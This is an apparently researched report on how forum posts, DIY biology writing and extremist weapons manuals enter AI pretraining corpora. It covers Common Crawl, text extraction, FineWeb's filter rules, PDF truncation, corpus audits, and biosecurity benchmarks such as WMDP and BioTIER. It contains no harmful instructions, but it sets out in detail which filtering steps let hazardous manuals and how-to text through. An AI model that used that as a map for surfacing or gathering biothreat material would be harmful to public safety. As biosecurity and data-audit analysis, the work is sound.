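# Forums, DIY Biology Communities and Extremist Manuals as Sources of Biothreat-Relevant Text in AI Training Data

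## What informal biothreat-relevant text is and how it reaches a training set

Informal biothreat-relevant text is writing about pathogens, toxins and hands-on biology from outside the scientific literature. It includes forum threads, question-and-answer pages, hobbyists' posts, and the poison or weapons handbooks that extremists share. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from a pretraining corpus, a body of text that can contain trillions of words. Much of that text comes from automated copies of the public web, so some of this informal text ends up in the corpus.

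Concern about what models pick up this way has grown with their knowledge of biology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. One possible safeguard is to remove dangerous text from the corpus before training. For informal text, how much this would achieve depends on whether the text is accurate enough to help anyone do harm, and on how often it passes the filters that turn a web crawl into a training set. Both factors have to be considered together, because letting through a single sound document may matter more than letting through a thousand mistaken threads.

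### Three kinds of text

General forums are the largest source of this text. Reddit is a site of user-run discussion boards, and Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, one of them for biology. Anyone can write there, usually under a pseudonym, so a doctoral student and a fourteen-year-old may answer the same question. People post to get an answer, to argue, or to pass the time. Their posts appear on ordinary HTML pages, with user names and vote counts scattered through the text. Votes give some sign of quality, though readers also upvote answers that are funny or merely confident.

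DIY biology communities produce a second, much smaller body of text. Their members are hobbyists, some with professional training, who do biology outside universities and companies, in community laboratories or at home. They write to share protocols, show results and get help with equipment, mostly on web pages (blogs, wikis, mailing-list archives), with the occasional protocol as a PDF. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic biology and biosecurity*, describe how policy debates came to use these communities as a symbol of the fear that biology was getting easier for people with bad intentions. They list that fear among five "myths", by which they mean misleading assumptions rather than outright falsehoods.

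Extremist manuals are handbooks of weapons or poison instructions that supporters of political or religious violence write or spread. The author is usually anonymous, and nobody can check the expertise he claims. Besides giving instructions, a manual can help its publisher recruit, impress or frighten people, even if none of its recipes work. Manuals typically circulate as files, often PDFs and sometimes scans, whereas a forum thread is a web page with its own address.

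File type affects whether text reaches a training set because the standard extraction tools for open training sets work on HTML. They can process a forum thread directly, but a PDF may need separate handling, and a scanned page contains no machine-readable text until someone runs character recognition on it. If a forum user pastes a passage from a manual into a post, however, the tools can extract it like any other web text.

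### From web page to training set

Most open training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A crawler, a program that follows links, downloads each page and stores the raw file. An extraction tool then separates the running text from menus, advertisements and code. A language classifier discards pages in unwanted languages, and heuristic rules, such as simple checks on length and repetition, discard pages that look like junk. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A quality filter, which can be a rule or a classifier, then keeps the pages it rates as useful for training, without regard to danger. Some developers also use a rule or classifier as a hazard filter, which removes pages it rates as relevant to weapons.

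Each step removes much of a very large supply of text. Common Crawl's November 2026 archive contains 2.2 billion pages. According to *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's raw page files took up about 83 tebibytes in compressed form and the extracted text less than 6. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that filtering for one well-known corpus removed about half of the documents because they were not in English, then 24 percent of the remainder for poor quality and 12 percent as duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that FineWeb, another open corpus, contains 15 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read) drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. A later, stricter version keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational. It has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the original, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

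Those figures are averages over the whole web. The survival rate of a particular kind of text, meaning the share left after a filtering step, can be far higher or lower. It depends partly on page format, so a comment section and a tutorial on the same subject may have quite different rates. None of the usual steps checks whether a page's claims are true, so a well-written page is just as likely to pass if its claims are false.

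### Four tests for operationally meaningful text

A text is operationally meaningful if it brings a reader closer to causing harm than other easily found text would. This depends on how accurate and complete it is, and on whether the reader could carry out what it describes.

A home-brewing thread is a harmless example. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives culturing yeast as an example of knowledge that a safe model should keep. Suppose someone posts on a home-brewing forum that a starter made from a sachet of yeast, sugar and warm water has done nothing for two days. One reply says the water was probably too hot and killed the yeast. Another wrongly advises adding much more sugar. A third says to wait until the starter "looks right".

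The thread is partly accurate, but the person asking can't tell the good reply from the bad one. It is incomplete because nobody gives a temperature or a quantity. The reader could carry out most of it in a kitchen, though "looks right" means little to someone who has never seen a healthy starter. As for the last test, the advice to use lukewarm water is already printed on the back of the sachet. The thread does add a diagnosis for someone who has already made the mistake, and packets and textbooks tend to leave such diagnoses out.

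A text is operationally meaningful only if it passes all four of these tests. A faithful copy of a textbook page is accurate but adds nothing. An invented recipe can give a number for every step and be easy to follow, yet be entirely wrong. A correct research protocol is useless to a reader who lacks the laboratory it assumes.

Existing measurements usually cover only some of the tests. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models hazardous and harmless biology questions and recorded whether each reply contained the substance of the requested information. They state that this scoring does not capture whether the content was actionable, complete or accurate, which are the first three tests. Amazon (2026) evaluated the Nova 2.0 Lite model against a threshold much closer to the last two. To meet it, the model must give material help beyond public tools or research,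 in a way that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

The gain in a person's performance from such help is called uplift, and it is measured against a comparison group. The result depends heavily on which group is chosen. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, so anything they could find with an ordinary search did not count as a gain.

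Informal text has trouble meeting the fourth test, because a person can usually reach any thread that a crawler can. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument that a model that merely looks up hazardous text with a search tool probably offers limited uplift, since the user could have run the search. The argument is weaker for text that a model was trained on, because pages vanish from the web after a crawler has copied them, and a model can combine fragments that no reader would have found in one place. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were about four times as accurate as the internet-only group on computer-based biology tasks, so models can evidently add something to open access. Their comparison was not designed to show how much of that comes from forums.

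### Tacit knowledge and the limits of written instructions

The third test, whether a reader could carry out the instructions, is where written text most often falls short. The reason is tacit knowledge: practical skill that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or by being shown. Jefferson and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell". They follow a classification by the sociologist Harry Collins:

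- Weak tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could write down but has not, through inability, unwillingness or inconvenience.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is skill in the body, such as a baker's feel for when dough is ready. Nobody can pass it on without the learner practising.
- Collective tacit knowledge develops when people with different expertise work together.

Researchers acquire all of these from colleagues in laboratories, often over years. This is much harder for people outside such institutions, and Jefferson and colleagues name DIY biologists and bioterrorists as two such groups. They report an analogy from a workshop they held with scientists and policy experts: engineers build aeroplanes systematically from well-characterised parts, but members of the public still cannot build and fly one.

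Forums are one of the places where people write down weak tacit knowledge, because they go there when a procedure has failed and others tell them what the official instructions omitted. If hobbyist text has special value in a training set, for good or ill, this knowledge is probably the source. Adding more text does not supply somatic knowledge, however. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, some with language models and some with only the internet. Both groups could read Reddit and Biology Stack Exchange, but both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with models put it ahead of any single model. These ratings are only opinions, but they fit the idea that people need to see some things done.

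Experts disagree about how strong this barrier is. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, think sceptics may overstate it. They write that expert virologists consider somatic skill important but don't rank it far above other bottlenecks, and that some tacit knowledge is not somatic at all. Language models already do fairly well on the part that can be put into words. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes an unpublished multiple-choice test whose questions are obscure either to anyone outside the field or to anyone who has not tried the protocol. Every model compared scored above 63 percent, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80 percent.

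*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents evidence that models can infer patterns from experts' decisions and write them out as steps for novices. That work did not concern biology, and decisions are easier to put into words than hand movements, but it suggests that some of the tacit knowledge experts cannot explain may eventually be written down.

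### Proxy knowledge and the WMDP-Bio benchmark

A public test made of dangerous facts would itself be a hazard, so researchers test proxy knowledge, which is biology that can be discussed publicly and stands in for the weapons-relevant kind. Li and colleagues chose questions whose answers are a precursor, a neighbour or a component of hazardous knowledge. The reasoning is that a model that doesn't know this nearby material is unlikely to know the dangerous material.

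The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions, down from 4,157 in an earlier version. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions, each with four possible answers. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality, and two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Its developers withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish.

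Li and colleagues also used those 122 questions to check the proxy. They tested two models on both the public and the private questions, before and after a procedure meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the two sets was similar each time, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonably good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, at least in multiple-choice form. Li and colleagues write that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to put the facts together in the right sequence.

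WMDP-Bio is dated, and Ho and Berg compare many of its questions to a science quiz. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, and they cut the set to 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the choices alone. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 90.0 percent accuracy on WMDP-Bio, slightly below the 90.9 percent of the model's predecessor, so the test is no longer very informative about the strongest models. It is still useful for smaller models that researchers train to measure a filter's effect. The benchmark is also limited as a measure of what models learn from informal text, because Li and colleagues drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers. A score therefore reflects what a model has absorbed from the scientific literature more than what it took from Reddit.

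### How small the catastrophic part of biology is

BioTIER is an attempt to define the hazard more narrowly than proxy tests, which can make all of biology seem hazardous. Marshall and colleagues, most of them at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sort biological content into three sets and propose a different policy for each.

| Risk set | What it contains | Proposed policy | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
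| Catastrophe Avoidance | The narrowest, highest-risk topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens | Exclude from training data; refuse general users | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research with real scientific uses and notable potential for misuse | Answer only legitimate scientific users | 149 |
| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, plus basic or widely known facts about risky subjects | Always answer | 144 |

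The prompt counts are the reverse of the real proportions. Nearly half of the 542 prompts belong to the first set because the benchmark exists to test refusals. Marshall and colleagues write that only a "tiny fraction" of tens of millions of published biology articles and decades of accumulated knowledge could pose a catastrophic risk. They support this with a conceptual diagram, not a measurement, but the general claim is plausible because so much of biology concerns subjects like crops, cancer and ecology. It also means that a filter that removes every page mentioning a pathogen will mostly remove harmless pages.

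The yeast thread would clearly fall into Related Biology. A manual is harder to place, because the sets are based on subject and potential for misuse, while the four tests also cover the quality of the particular text. Instructions on a catastrophic subject belong in the first set even if they are entirely wrong.

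## What crawl records and corpus audits show about forums and manuals

A crawler has to find a page before a filter can keep or discard it. Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, put the Common Crawl archive at 240 billion captures of 70 billion distinct addresses, but described its holdings as "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl".

### What a crawler can reach

A crawler finds pages by following links and gets the same content as a visitor without an account. Before fetching pages from a site, it normally reads robots.txt, a small file in which the owner lists which crawlers may visit which parts of the site. The file can't block a crawler, but Common Crawl's crawler follows it. A forum thread can therefore enter Common Crawl's archive only if someone has linked to it, the owner permits crawling, no login is required, and the page is still online when the crawler visits.

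A thread that is missing from the newest crawl may still be in an older one. Common Crawl (2026) explains that its crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change. Old forum threads, where the last reply may be ten years old, are such pages. Coverage also depends on a site's popularity. The crawler retained few pages from Common Crawl's own website in 2020, and more as the site became better known. A community laboratory's wiki probably gets thin coverage because few other sites link to it. Corpora such as FineWeb, which combine many crawls, should catch more of this slow-changing text than any single crawl does.

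Common Crawl's records of each crawl are public. *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024) describes an index of less than 200 gigabytes per crawl that lists the addresses the crawler requested, with the file type, language and result for each. A researcher could use it to count the pages Common Crawl holds from a named forum without downloading the crawl, but the count would not show what people had written on those pages.

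### Reddit and Stack Exchange

In June 2024, Reddit announced that it would change its robots.txt file and continue to limit or block unknown crawlers, with an exception for good-faith users such as researchers and the Internet Archive. The change followed reports that AI start-ups were bypassing such rules to gather text, according to Cyprus Mail's *Reddit to update web standard to block automated website scraping* (2024). Willison (2024) reports that from about 25 June the new file disallowed all crawlers across the whole site. Google's tools appeared to receive a different version. Google had a deal to license Reddit's content for AI training, at a rumoured price of $60 million. OpenAI also had a deal, and anyone else who wanted Reddit text for training would need one, according to The Verge's *Reddit escalates its fight against AI bots*.

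Common Crawl archives from after that date should therefore contain very little of Reddit, but a corpus built from many years of crawls still includes older threads from earlier archives. New threads go mainly to companies that pay for them, and outsiders cannot inspect those companies' training data, so audits of open corpora may understate how much recent forum text the largest commercial models were trained on.

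Reddit has also sued companies that it says took its text without a licence. In its case against Anthropic, a federal judge found in September 2026 that Reddit's user agreement bound the company, and cited an alleged 100,000 visits by its bots. The ruling concerned where the claims should be heard, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*. In a second case, Reddit alleges that the AI company Perplexity and the data-scraping firm SerpApi took its posts from Google's search results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that the suit may go ahead, and Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* reports that the judge "largely declined to dismiss" it. Neither ruling establishes how much Reddit text any model was trained on. If the allegations are right,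 though, a site's robots.txt is a poor guide to whether its threads are in a commercial training set.

Stack Exchange users' posts carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse them with attribution. For years the company put regular dumps of all public questions and answers on the Internet Archive, so developers could get the text without a crawler. In July 2024 the company moved new dumps to its own site, where users have to log in and accept a statement that the file is not for training a large language model. It has also licensed its data to Google and OpenAI. The older dumps keep their licence, and many people have copies.

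Some open corpora contain forum text that their developers added separately from the web crawl. The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, includes text from Stack Exchange's data dumps. Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes Reddit text from Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit posts. A full dump includes every public thread on Biology Stack Exchange, including any that Common Crawl missed. Estimating how much biology forum text a model was trained on therefore requires the developer's list of data sources as well as the crawl records, but most leading developers do not publish such a list.

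### Closed forums, messaging channels and deleted pages

A crawler does not create accounts, so Common Crawl is missing almost all text from forums that show their threads only to members, as well as text from private groups on messaging services. It may include some public channels, because some services also show them as ordinary web pages. Extremists who share manuals have good reason to prefer closed spaces, and hobbyists have moved much of their everyday conversation from mailing lists to chat servers because chat is convenient. The text that the crawl captures from both groups therefore tends to be older and more public.

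If a moderator deletes a post before the crawler arrives, the archive never receives it, but a copy that has already been archived usually stays there. Common Crawl publishes a registry of the legal opt-out requests it receives, but how thoroughly it acts on them is in dispute. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that in November 2025 the foundation denied an allegation in *The Atlantic* that it had misled publishers about removing their content. Even completely removing a post from the archive would not remove it from training sets that developers had already made from the archive.

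### Why manuals are a special case

Manuals that circulate as PDFs face more obstacles to entering a training corpus than forum threads do. Many sit on file-hosting services, which delete terrorist material when someone reports it and often put files behind a download button or a temporary link that a crawler cannot follow. A PDF linked directly from an ordinary web page is easier to collect. However, more than 99 percent of Common Crawl's pages are HTML, and Thompson notes that the text files it publishes with each crawl cover only HTML. A corpus built from those files therefore contains no PDFs, even if the crawler fetched some.

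Common Crawl also cuts off long files. Until early 2025 it kept only the first mebibyte (MiB, about a million bytes) of each file. Nagel and Vaughan (2025), in *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, announced a new limit of 5 MiB, and Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) still gives that figure. With the change, the share of truncated files fell from 25.7 percent to 6.8 percent for PDFs and from 2.2 percent to 0.04 percent for HTML, so the limit hardly affects forum threads.

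Counting files understates how much text was lost to truncation. Foppiano (2026), in *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text*, studied 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl, using a collection for which other researchers had downloaded the truncated files again in full. They took roughly 6 million files from Common Crawl and fetched nearly 2 million from their original addresses, according to Digital Corpora's *Types of Common Crawl Data used*. Foppiano found that the old limit had truncated 23 percent of the documents, which held 63 percent of the text. Under the 5 MiB limit, the figures would have been 6 percent and 30 percent.

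Software can read little of a truncated PDF. The table that lists where each page is stored usually comes near the end of the file, so the cut removes it. Foppiano trimmed 1.2 million files to the old limit and ran two common extraction tools on them. One tool could open almost none of the files and recovered 1.4 percent of their text. The other rebuilt the missing table and opened almost every file, but it found no text in 72 percent of them and recovered 11.4 percent of the text overall.

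The effect on manuals depends on how they were made. Most of a large PDF's bytes are images and fonts. The median truncated file in Foppiano's collection was 2.6 megabytes, compared with 190 kilobytes for the rest. A manual typed in a word processor could easily have fitted under the old limit, even with many pages. A scanned or heavily illustrated manual would probably have exceeded it, and many scans would exceed the new limit too.

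The larger change came when developers started to build training sets from the PDFs themselves. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens made from PDFs in all of Common Crawl's archives. Its developers identified 303 million truncated files and tried to download each one again from its original address. They retrieved 162 million and added the 137 million that were usable PDFs to 1.3 billion files that Common Crawl had stored whole. About 475 million documents remained after they removed duplicates and other unwanted files, according to Foppiano.

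Nearly half of the truncated files could not be fetched again, and the success rate was much lower for older crawls. If a host had deleted a long manual after the crawl, refetching would not have recovered it. A short manual needed no second download because Common Crawl already had the whole file.

FinePDFs also includes scans, which earlier text corpora mostly left out. Its developers trained a classifier to recognise PDFs without usable text and sent those to a model that transcribes page images. Such models transcribe well, but Hugging Face warns that they can invent names, tables or whole pages, and that these inventions are hard to detect. The model it chose sometimes invented fluent paragraphs for blank or purely graphic pages. The developers found this on roughly 0.1 percent of pages and removed the cases they could identify. Transcribed documents in a training set may therefore contain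 errors that were not in the originals.

The filters that Hugging Face describes for FinePDFs remove duplicates, advertising bait, and personal data such as email addresses, but none screens for dangerous content. The classifier for advertising bait scores each document from 0 to 5 and discards English documents that score below 1. Its scoring guide gives a 4 to how-to guides and instruction manuals, so a legible extremist manual would probably pass if the crawler had found it. Hugging Face does not report whether any such manuals passed.

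PDFs remain a small part of the crawl. Dual Lab (2026), a PDF software company, counted 20.6 million in the June 2026 archive, about 1 percent of its pages. More than half were three pages or shorter. Dual Lab's report still lists the old size limit of 1 megabyte. The total is large enough to make PDFs worth auditing, because the longest and most complete manuals are more likely to be in this format than in a forum thread.

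### What audits of harmful content have measured

Early audits looked mainly for hate speech and pornography. The best known, by Luccioni and Viviano in 2021, examined 1 percent of the files in one Common Crawl archive, about 81 gigabytes. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) summarises its findings as hate speech on 2 to 6 percent of pages and sexually explicit content on about 2 percent. In 2023 the *Washington Post*, working with the Allen Institute for AI, ranked the websites in C4, a corpus Google made from a 2019 crawl. The list included a long-running white supremacist forum and the anonymous message board 4chan, although C4's developers had removed pages containing words from a blocklist. These audits established that text from extremist sites reaches training sets, but most posts on such sites are opinion and abuse, so the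 audits provide little evidence about whether instructions reach them too.

The most detailed recent audit is *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), which used OpenAI's GPT-4o to classify 1 million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The model labeled each page "safe", "topical" or "toxic" for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. "Safe" pages have nothing to do with the harm. "Topical" pages discuss it neutrally or usefully, as in a news report on a bombing or an IBM article explaining ethical hacking. "Toxic" pages promote the harm or give instructions for it, as in a detailed guide to financial fraud.

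The table gives the share of pages with each label across all five categories combined and in the two where an extremist manual would most likely fall.

| Label and category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical, all categories | 3.44% | 6.81% | 10.63% |
| Toxic, all categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, illegal activities | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Toxic, illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
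| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The topical pages in the first row are mostly news, health and legal writing, which Mendu and colleagues want developers to keep, so the threefold difference does not mean that FineWeb is three times as dangerous as the raw crawl. Quality filters discard many of the shopping pages in the raw crawl, so everything else takes up a larger share of what remains.

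The toxic rows are more relevant. Toxic pages about illegal activities made up 0.8 percent of Common Crawl and 0.9 percent of FineWeb, so they seem to have passed FineWeb's filters at about the average rate. Topical pages about illegal activities rose from 0.6 to 2.4 percent, which would mean that they passed at about four times the average rate. These comparisons are rough because the samples did not necessarily come from the same crawls, but they suggest that quality filtering gives little protection against how-to pages on illegal subjects in general.

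The numbers are much weaker evidence about manuals. Smuggling accounted for 47 percent of the toxic pages about illegal activities and hacking for 33 percent, which leaves about a fifth for everything else. The model's accuracy on this category is also uncertain, because the test set of 491 pages, labelled by two experts, contained only 21 such pages. The model's precision and recall for the category were both 0.77, so about three-quarters of the pages it flagged belonged there, and it found about three-quarters of the pages it should have. Its recall for toxic pages about hate and violence was only 0.61. News reports that quoted hateful statements were a common source of confusion.

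The labels also depend on the writer's apparent intent. A recipe in a hateful manual would count as toxic even if it could never work, while a calm and correct laboratory protocol might count as safe. A DIY biology thread about growing yeast would also count as safe and fall among the roughly 90 percent of pages that the audit did not examine further. Mendu and colleagues also gave six language models the openings of 10,376 passages and found that 26.7 percent of the continuations were toxic, rising to 76 percent when the opening was toxic. The models had clearly absorbed this kind of writing, but the researchers did not test whether any instructions in it were correct.

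### Searching a whole corpus

Because a sample can miss rare clusters of harmful pages, Altemir Marinas and colleagues instead built a search engine over training data for SwissAI, a Swiss project to develop an open language model. For every word, their index lists each document that contains it and the position where it occurs. The index covers 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb. They also indexed a version of FineWeb-Edu, the stricter, educational edition of FineWeb, in 95 separate parts, and had searched three of them at the time of their report.

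The searches covered slurs, obscenities and a list of misinformation phrases generated by ChatGPT. The results show that a keyword match is weak evidence of harmful content. In the German data, the top results for a common insult included a satirical wiki and a shop selling mugs with the phrase on them. In the educational data, the first result for "vaccines cause autism" was a parenting site explaining that they do not. A search for biological terms would have the same problem on a larger scale, because almost every page that mentions a dangerous pathogen is news, medical information or research.

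Searching for exact passages is more promising. Altemir Marinas and colleagues tested this by searching the small Swiss German collection for random passages of up to 300 words taken from it. They found at least 98.7 percent at every length, usually in about a tenth of a second or less. An auditor who already had a manual could use this method to check whether a corpus contained it, or whether a forum user had pasted a page of it into a post. The method would miss paraphrases, translations and badly transcribed scans, and it could not find a manual the auditor had never seen. Altemir Marinas and colleagues report no searches for weapons material.

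### What the missing count implies

No public audit counts biothreat manuals or DIY biology threads in a pretraining corpus, and the audits above have no category for either. Developers of hazard filters report how many pages their filters remove, but those totals combine textbooks, journal articles and news with any informal text.

The audits could not have detected such texts at the frequencies one would expect, so the absence of a count is not evidence that they are rare. Suppose that copies or long extracts of a particular manual appear on 100 pages of a crawl with 2.2 billion pages. A random sample of 1 million pages would have only about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. If experts read the entire sample and found no manuals, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 pages in a million contained one, which would still allow for some 6,600 pages in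 the full crawl. An automatic classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless page in a thousand would produce about 1,000 false alarms in the sample, and somebody would have to read every flagged page to find the real cases. Mendu and colleagues also studied only English, while extremists publish manuals in many languages.

Closed channels, deletions, file hosts and the size limit all keep some manuals out of training sets, and HTML corpora exclude the PDFs that remain, so the absence of a count does not justify assuming that training sets are full of them. Much of the DIY biology community's writing, by contrast, is on open web pages, and nothing in the usual process would exclude it. Some of it is therefore almost certainly in every large web corpus, though the amount is uncertain.

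### Why such counts are hard to publish

An auditor who wants to count manuals has to possess them, which is a legal risk in some countries. Section 58 of the United Kingdom's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such material online, and the maximum sentence is 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and Parliament has made clear that academic research and journalism can qualify, but a researcher may still be arrested before relying on it. In 2008 police detained a postgraduate student at the University of Nottingham for about a week because he had downloaded an al-Qaeda training manual for his research, then released him without charge.

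The British offence also requires that the person knew what kind of information they had. This gives anyone who holds a large web corpus an awkward incentive not to look for manuals. A developer who has never looked can truthfully say it doesn't know whether there are any, but once an audit finds one, it knows and has to decide what to do with the file. American law is more permissive about possession, but it prohibits distributing instructions for weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use them in a violent crime. Most audits are unlikely to come close to breaking that law, though university lawyers and ethics boards may still prefer that researchers study something else.

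Publishing an audit of pathogen manuals could help people find them. Audits normally give examples so that readers can check the labels. Mendu and colleagues list web addresses for each category, including toxic ones, and Altemir Marinas and colleagues print the address beneath every search result. This is reasonable for insults and vaccine myths, but the same table for pathogen manuals would be a directory of them, and readers could use even a count by website to work out where to look. Releasing the search tool without the results would not help much, since anyone could then run the searches. Altemir Marinas and colleagues want independent outsiders to be able to audit training data through open indexes, which is a sound aim for most kinds of harmful text but conflicts here with keeping the material hard to find.

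A small group with legal clearance could avoid part of the problem by comparing the manuals it already holds with a corpus, having experts read the matches, and publishing only a total and an estimate of how many matches it missed. Other researchers would have to take the result largely on trust, because they could not repeat the work without the same clearance and files.

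## How much forum text survives quality filters

An archived thread still has to pass through an extraction tool, several sets of rules and usually a classifier before a model trains on it. Some of the rules penalise the layout of threads, but one widely used classifier favours the way people write on forums.

### Extraction and site blocklists

Common Crawl publishes ready-made text files alongside its raw pages, but *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that these files retain too much menu text and boilerplate. FineWeb's developers instead extracted text from the raw HTML with trafilatura, an open-source tool that looks for a page's main text. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *DataComp-LM* when they built DCLM, an open corpus and test bed for filtering methods. On a set of 22 tasks, models trained on the ready-made files scored 20.7, compared with 24.5 for text extracted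 with trafilatura and 24.1 for text extracted with a second tool, resiliparse. Li, Fang and colleagues chose resiliparse because it runs eight times faster than trafilatura.

Forums are hard for text extraction tools to process because a thread has no single main text. On a blog, the article is the main text and readers' comments are in a separate block, which developers can exclude when using trafilatura. A mistaken blog post about brewing could then enter the corpus without the comment that corrected it. On a forum, the posts are the main content, and the tool has to separate them from user names, dates and buttons. Later processing steps do not restore replies that the tool has dropped.

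The next filter is a site blocklist. FineWeb's blocklist removes adult sites, and RefinedWeb's also targets fraud, gambling and violent sites. These categories would not normally include a general forum or a community laboratory's website. They might include an extremist group's site, but a blocklist would remove it only if the list's maintainers had found it.

RefinedWeb also has a second list, which excludes sites such as Wikipedia and GitHub because developers may want to add them separately. Li and colleagues tested a mix in which a third of the text came from Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, research papers and GitHub. The mix improved models trained on weaker web corpora but lowered the score of a model trained on DCLM's filtered pages from 31.1 to 29.9. A developer with a good web filter may therefore have little reason to add a forum dump.

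### Rules on punctuation, repetition and line length

FineWeb keeps a page only if a language classifier scores it at 0.65 or higher for English. The page must then pass rules borrowed from MassiveText, the training set of the earlier model Gopher. These rules check features such as word count, the presence of common function words and the amount of repetition.

FineWeb's developers also tested filtering rules from C4. The strictest deletes every line that does not end in a punctuation mark, including lines in forum posts where the writer left off the final full stop. The developers found that this rule improved one benchmark more than any other C4 rule did, but they left it out because it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. They kept C4's milder rules, which discard very short pages, pages with curly brackets (usually a sign of code) and lines about cookies or JavaScript.

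They also wrote three rules of their own. They compared more than 50 statistics for a better and a worse version of the same 2013 crawl and picked 16 possible cut-offs, based on values that were more common in the worse version. They then trained small models to test the cut-offs and kept the three that helped most. The resulting rules remove pages where 12 percent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, where repeated lines hold at least 10 percent of the characters, or where at least 67 percent of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together, the rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens in the test crawl.

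The home-brewing thread about inactive yeast, which has a question and three replies, shows how these rules work. Suppose the extraction tool keeps the title and, for each post, two 120-character lines ending in full stops, a user name, a date and a row of buttons reading "Reply Share Report". That comes to 21 lines and about 1,165 characters. Now suppose two more people each add a few words of sympathy without a full stop. The table shows the original thread, the longer thread, and the longer thread with the names, dates and buttons removed.

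| FineWeb removes a page if | Original thread | Two short replies added | Longer thread, posts and title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation | 8 of 21 (38%) | 8 of 29 (28%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| Repeated lines hold 10% or more of its characters | 5% | 7% | 0% |
| 67% or more of its lines are under 30 characters | 12 of 21 (57%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Result | Kept | Removed | Kept |

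Two kind but uninformative replies are enough to remove the whole page, including the reply with the right diagnosis. With cleaner extraction, the same six posts pass easily. The thread is invented, but it shows why forums with a lot of clutter around each post will lose more threads than forums with long posts and a plain layout. The rules also have little to do with accuracy. If the user who wrongly recommended more sugar had given correct advice in a sentence of the same length, every number in the table would be the same.

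### Deduplication

Forum software often shows the same thread at several web addresses, for example sorted by date and sorted by votes. FineWeb's deduplication compares pages by their overlapping five-word sequences, groups those that are at least about 75 percent similar, and keeps one random page from each group.

FineWeb's developers first deduplicated all 96 crawls together, which removed as much as 90 percent of the oldest ones. To their surprise, the text that remained from an old crawl was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore deduplicated each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion of about 36 trillion tokens. An old thread that appears in ten crawls can thus appear ten times in FineWeb, as could any manual that had reached the archive as a web page. Deduplication would not catch a page of a manual pasted into a long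 discussion, because most of the surrounding text would be different.

Other developers do remove copies across crawls. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) started with 248.4 billion pages from 101 crawls and ended with 23.6 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 70.5 billion pages. A language filter then cut these by half, and quality rules removed 32 percent of the rest. Most pages in a raw crawl are therefore removed because they are copies or in the wrong language, before any quality rules are applied.

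### Two classifiers and their training examples

Many developers now add a classifier that ranks the remaining pages. Two of the best documented, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, treat forums very differently because their developers had different ideas of a good page.

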